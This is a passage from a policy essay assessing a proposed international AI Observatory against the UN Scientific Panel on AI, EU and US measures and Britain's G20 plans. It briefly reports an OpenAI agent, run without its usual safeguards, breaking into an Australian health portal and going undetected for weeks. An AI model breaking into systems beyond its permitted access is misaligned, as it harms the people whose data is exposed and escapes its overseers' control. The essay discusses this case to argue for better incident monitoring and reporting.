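Apparently nobody outside OpenAI knew before 10 September, so a database that relied on press reports or governments would have had no entry. One that relied on companies would have had none until OpenAI chose to report it. The registry wouldn't have helped either, because the agent was an internal system with no public users and would have ranked near the bottom on the first two measures.

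A legal duty to report within, say, three days could have cut most of the 29 days. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of agent runs. Whistleblowers couldn't have shortened them either, since employees can't report a breach the company hasn't noticed. To reduce that delay, companies would have to monitor their agents more closely while they run.

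The Observatory might have helped most at the end, by giving OpenAI an obvious place to send the report and passing it to the right people in Canberra. Its staff would have needed to know which reports to pass on, and to whom. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that no operational criteria existed for deciding when an AI incident calls for international coordination.

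Australia now intends to require reports itself. In November 2026 its government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident, including to consider mandatory reporting with a deadline and to explore protections for companies and others who disclose incidents or near misses. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported. But the review created no reporting rule or start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out, and the legislation is not due until 2027.

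If other countries follow, national laws could require the reports and the Observatory could collect them in one format. This is probably the easiest way to make the database work, though the 2023 plan doesn't propose it.

### Facts, rules and secrets

Mulgan and colleagues say the Observatory should focus on "facts and analysis more than prescription". Two of its functions strain that promise.

Model laws are the milder problem, since a government can ignore them, and a menu of several options with their likely effects would be close to what the IPCC already does. A single recommended text is harder to call neutral because whoever drafts it has to decide, for example, whether a developer or a hospital pays when a diagnostic system misses a tumour. This is the kind of political choice Mulgan thinks experts shouldn't make.

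Rules on access to models are regulation. A company that must open its model to outside examiners bears costs and risks leaks, and it will want to know who can make it comply. The MIT version avoids both problems by dropping these ideas. It is more consistent, but it gives small countries less help with their laws and gives examiners no access to models.

A more serious problem is that the Observatory needs information that companies keep secret, and none of the three versions gives it the legal power to obtain it. The IPCC can manage without such a power because climate scientists publish their results. AI developers may consider their training methods, spending and agents' misbehaviour to be trade secrets or embarrassing, and the Observatory could only ask them for this information. Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation also had no legal power to demand information.

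The plan relies mainly on whistleblowers to get around this, but the American model is hard to copy. The best-known US scheme, at the Securities and Exchange Commission, pays informants between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when a case brings in more than $1 million. The Observatory would collect no fines, so it would need another source of money for rewards. It also couldn't protect an employee in California from dismissal or a lawsuit, because only national law could do that.

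The three versions also do not specify a budget, host organisation or voting rule. That is forgivable in short articles meant to start a discussion, but the IPCC's recent troubles show how much these details matter. Its members decide by consensus, so a few governments can hold up the timetable. The Observatory's membership would be more complicated, because it would include scientific bodies and universities as well as governments. If a university did not have the same vote as China, it would be unclear what its membership meant.

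### Why governments might trust it and join

The authors admit that winning legitimacy "will not be easy". They hope to earn it partly through the mixed membership, open selection of experts to limit conflicts of interest, and formal links with established bodies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology. Mulgan and Siddarth put more weight on the quality of the Observatory's work, which they say would have to provide much of its legitimacy. This is the better argument, though it doesn't help in the first few years, when there would be little work to judge.

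The authors don't expect rival states to agree on policy. In 2023 China was proposing to ban language models from producing content that "subverts state power", while the United States was likely to want as much freedom as possible. They argue that both could use the same facts and still write opposite laws. They also say that no country will benefit from out-of-control AI, just as none benefits from out-of-control pathogens.

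That is a reasonable case for sharing information about accidents. The case is weaker for the registry and the spending data, because a government that believes it is ahead in AI may not want rivals to know what it is building or how much it spends.

The comparison with pathogens also supports requiring governments to report incidents, which the proposal doesn't include. A country that reports an epidemic may lose trade and tourists, so governments are tempted to keep quiet. China was slow to share what it knew about SARS in 2003. Two years later, governments revised the International Health Regulations, which now require a country to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak as a possible international emergency.

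## How does the Observatory compare with rival plans and with what now exists?

Several groups proposed something like a climate panel for AI in 2023, and two of their plans make useful comparisons with the Observatory.

Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and ten co-authors published *International Institutions for Advanced AI* in July, the same month as the fullest version of Mulgan's plan. The paper describes four possible bodies. One, the Commission on Frontier AI, would help governments and experts reach a scientific consensus on the opportunities and risks of the most advanced systems. Another would set standards and monitor whether countries kept to them.

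*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out the other plan on 27 October, a few days before the Bletchley summit. Its seven authors include Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic.

| | Observatory | International Panel on AI Safety | Commission on Frontier AI |
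|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI, including its effects on jobs, schools and health care | Safety and security | Opportunities and risks of advanced AI |
| Members | Governments, scientific bodies and universities | Experts from around the world | Governments, advised by experts |
| Powers | None to compel anyone, but might set rules on access to models | None; fact-finding only at first | None; another body would set standards |
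| Authors' ties to industry | Universities and research groups | Three of seven had run technology companies | Some worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI |

Mulgan could easily see the safety panel as an example of the distraction he complains about, because people from the industry proposed it, it would study only safety and security, and it would avoid regulatory authority. The Observatory would also leave regulation to governments, so the more important difference is scope. Neither rival body would cover a welfare algorithm like Rotterdam's.

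Suleyman and colleagues have a better answer to the problem of company secrets. Their panel would protect intellectual property so that companies felt comfortable sharing detailed information with it. But the panel might learn things it couldn't publish, and companies could still withhold other information.

### The UN's panel

None of these plans became an institution, but the UN created its own panel, the UN Scientific Panel on AI. Member states set up the panel through the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution they adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. Its 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommended them after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation.

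The panel's job is narrower than the Observatory's. It assesses existing research in an annual report and shorter briefs. It may not prescribe policy or consider military uses of AI, which are one of the eight fields in Mulgan's matrix. The resolution provided no new UN money, and the panel has relied on donations from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

It has at least been quick. The members first met in March 2026 and published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) on 1 July. It covers seven domains:

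- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management and governance

The panel's main message is that governments face an "evidence dilemma": by the time they have good evidence, it may be too late to act on it. Many of its examples are the present-day harms that Mulgan wants governments to notice. In Tigrinya, for example, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides".

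Five days later the UN opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, a two-day meeting that the same resolution created. In a Brookings Institution briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first international AI forum where all 193 member states sat alongside companies, academics and campaigners. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented the report but declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicise the evidence. At a Brookings discussion later that month, some participants called the Geneva talks abstract. The next Dialogue is in New York in May 2027, and governments have not yet agreed to hold any after that.

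The panel's independence is in dispute. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that those countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for influence. They settled on a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own rules. He adds that four of the 40 members work mainly for big US technology firms.

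In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the panel named its donors without disclosing how much they gave and published no declarations of members' interests. The resolution requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but it doesn't provide for public access to these disclosures. Tucker and colleagues also think the report focuses too much on advanced AI and catastrophe and too little on everyday harms. That seems harsh, since the report has chapters on child safety and elections, but they are right that the panel should explain how it chose its priorities.

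### Who does the six jobs now?

Parts of the Observatory's incident database already exist. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find cases in news reports and so misses any that journalists haven't reported. In 2025 the OECD also published a common format for incident reports, which other bodies have been slow to adopt.

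Laws fill some of that gap. The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most powerful general models report serious incidents to the AI Office. California's law, SB 53, covers four kinds of incident, mostly concerning deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in that hurt nobody would probably not count. Tanner and colleagues report that California and New York have coordinated their definitions. No country is required to pass incident reports on to other countries, and no institution pools them.

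The EU's database of high-risk systems is the closest equivalent to the Observatory's registry. Developers will have to register systems for purposes such as hiring, policing and deciding who receives benefits. The EU selects systems by purpose instead of counting users, so welfare-scoring software must be registered even if no claimant uses it. This test is simpler than the Observatory's three measures and probably better. However, the public can't see the entries on policing and migration. In 2026 the EU also postponed the duties on high-risk systems by 16 months, so developers have little reason to register before December 2027.

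The United States has started something like a registry that only officials can read. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for designating "covered frontier models" and invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Five companies have also agreed to let a federal centre evaluate their models, but examiners from countries such as Kenya or Uruguay have no comparable access.

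Governments can get basic facts about AI from Stanford's AI Index, the OECD's policy observatory and research groups such as Epoch AI. Some of these facts are now fairly clear. For example, the UN panel reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%.

Investment is harder to track. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the think tank Chatham House, puts China's AI investment at $98 billion and America's at $110 billion. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the Chinese one is a forecast of AI investment in 2025, while the American one, from the AI Index, counts only private investment already reported. Getting countries to count in the same way would be useful, but nobody has the authority to do it.

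Two bodies now assess AI's effects on society: the UN panel and a group of scientists supported by staff from Britain's AI Security Institute. The group's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is part of a series that governments commissioned at Bletchley. The series covers the risks of general-purpose AI, so it leaves out facial recognition and most of AI's benefits. Ireland's representative complained that the tone of an early edition was "excessively negative".

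The UN panel has a broader scope but can only use existing research. It found that current studies on jobs allow no clear conclusion. An Observatory working group would have the same problem unless it could collect its own data, for example from payroll records.

Policy options and model laws are the most neglected of the six functions. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found little evidence about which work. It plans a brief on the subject. UNESCO helps countries assess how ready they are for AI, but no international body seems to work mainly on drafting AI laws for small governments. Written submissions to the UN before the Geneva meeting, over 1,500 in all, suggest demand for this kind of help, because governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first. Most other groups put safety first.

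The UN panel, the safety report's scientists and Stanford each produce an annual report. These reports mostly lack the forecasts of technology two to three years ahead that the Observatory would make. Such forecasts are difficult. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Over two years, the slower rate would multiply the length by about 11 and the faster one by 64. A government planning for its civil service would need to know which rate to expect.

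### Could one body do all of this?

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, argues that no single institution could meet every need of an international assessment. Including every government gives a report political weight but slows it down, and relying on peer-reviewed research makes it rigorous but leaves out what companies know and haven't published. The paper therefore recommends that the UN write a broad report with governments every few years and that independent scientists write a yearly one on the risks of advanced AI.

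The UN instead set up a fast panel of scientists and kept governments at a distance, although the paper had warned that such a panel might lose the legitimacy that government involvement brings. The UN panel and the safety report, both led by Bengio, now look rather alike, and nobody writes the slower report that governments would have to approve.

This objection is serious for the Observatory's annual report, which would have to be quick, global and authoritative. It matters much less for a database, because governments can disagree about what the Medicare breach means and still accept that it happened on 19 June.

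Pouget and colleagues also compared possible hosts for the yearly report, a question that Mulgan and his co-authors left open for the Observatory. They rated the OECD strong on competence but mixed on inclusiveness, since China is unlikely to join as an equal partner. They rated the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, higher on independence and inclusiveness, but it often raises money one project at a time.

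Huw Roberts and colleagues, in *Global AI governance: Barriers and pathways forward* (2024), doubt the need for a new central body. They argue that rivalry between states and weak international institutions would hamper it, and that governments would do better to strengthen and coordinate what already exists. Mulgan and colleagues had worried about the opposite danger of "multiple unconnected efforts, none of which achieve sufficient traction".

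By the summer of 2026, there were several efforts besides the UN's panel and Dialogue. A commission of about 44 members brought together heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia and Amazon. The United States led a group of 24 signatories on AI supply chains, and 29 countries had signed up to a World AI Cooperation Organization that China proposed. Mulgan's worry was justified, but the number of efforts also supports Roberts's case, because a new Observatory would add yet another. It would be cheaper to give the missing functions to existing institutions. When the General Assembly reviews its panel's mandate, for instance, it could let the panel collect data.

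Wilkinson and colleagues are more pessimistic about both old and new institutions. They say that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty, and that China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Rapid progress may therefore come only after a crisis. Their precedents include the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international nuclear safety norms, and the financial crash of 2007–08, which led to the Financial Stability Board and tougher rules for banks.

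This is less damaging to the Observatory than it sounds. The same authors found that governments respond best to a crisis when they already have institutions, experts and monitoring, and a working incident database would be part of that monitoring. The obstacles they describe mainly block binding limits, though China's objection would also block the Observatory's rules on access to models. The break-ins of 2026, a small test of the crisis theory, pushed Australia towards reporting rules but produced no global body, perhaps because the damage was limited.

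Even agreeing on facts can be political. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares official definitions of AI since 2019. The OECD's 2019 definition described systems that work towards "human-defined objectives", but the OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The UN panel's definition leaves out objectives and describes machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio thinks this omission hides the people who design AI systems, and that governments will copy it into their policies.

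He is partly right. "Human-defined" no longer fits agents that pursue goals nobody gave them, and he acknowledges that the panel elsewhere blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment. But the wording would matter in an incident database. A clerk could record that an AI agent broke into an Australian health portal, or that OpenAI ran an agent without its usual safeguards and the agent broke in. Both are true, but only the second identifies who could have prevented the break-in. The Observatory could require every record to name the organisation that ran the system and the safeguards it chose.

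### How much influence has the proposal had?

The proposal for the Observatory has had little documented influence. The Carnegie Council notes that Adam Day, head of the Geneva office of the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research, referred to it in his 2024 book *The Forever Crisis*.

The UN panel's documented origin is a recommendation by a High-Level Advisory Body on AI, in the report *Governing AI for Humanity*, rather than the Observatory proposal. Governments committed to creating the panel in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The resolution that set it up doesn't mention the Observatory, and none of the six people who proposed the Observatory is on the panel.

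The similarities don't necessarily show that the Observatory influenced the panel. When the panel's report came out, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That is very nearly the Observatory's premise, but many people had the same thought. The comparison with the IPCC wasn't new in 2023 either. France and Canada had announced an AI panel modelled on the IPCC in 2018, and it became the Global Partnership on AI.

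### Britain's plan for a global code

Britain is planning the next attempt at a global agreement. In September 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, told the General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reported from the speech that he wants common principles and standards that guarantee "transparency and access". He then promised his party conference a "new global code", according to Breese. By the end of November the plan was called the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reported that it would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

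The G20 is a sensible place to try. Its members include the United States, China, India, the EU and the UK, all of which Mulgan and his co-authors said the Observatory would have to convince. Most small countries are outside it, although the African Union has a seat. The G20 has no permanent staff, so some other organisation would have to receive the incident reports. It has solved this problem before by giving the OECD much of its work on corporate tax avoidance.

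The main difficulty is winning American support. The White House opposes global governance of AI, as EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) reported in October. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico, also lists China's own ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles.

Burnham has also decided to seek an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He will therefore be asking other governments to endorse incident reporting while no British AI law requires it.
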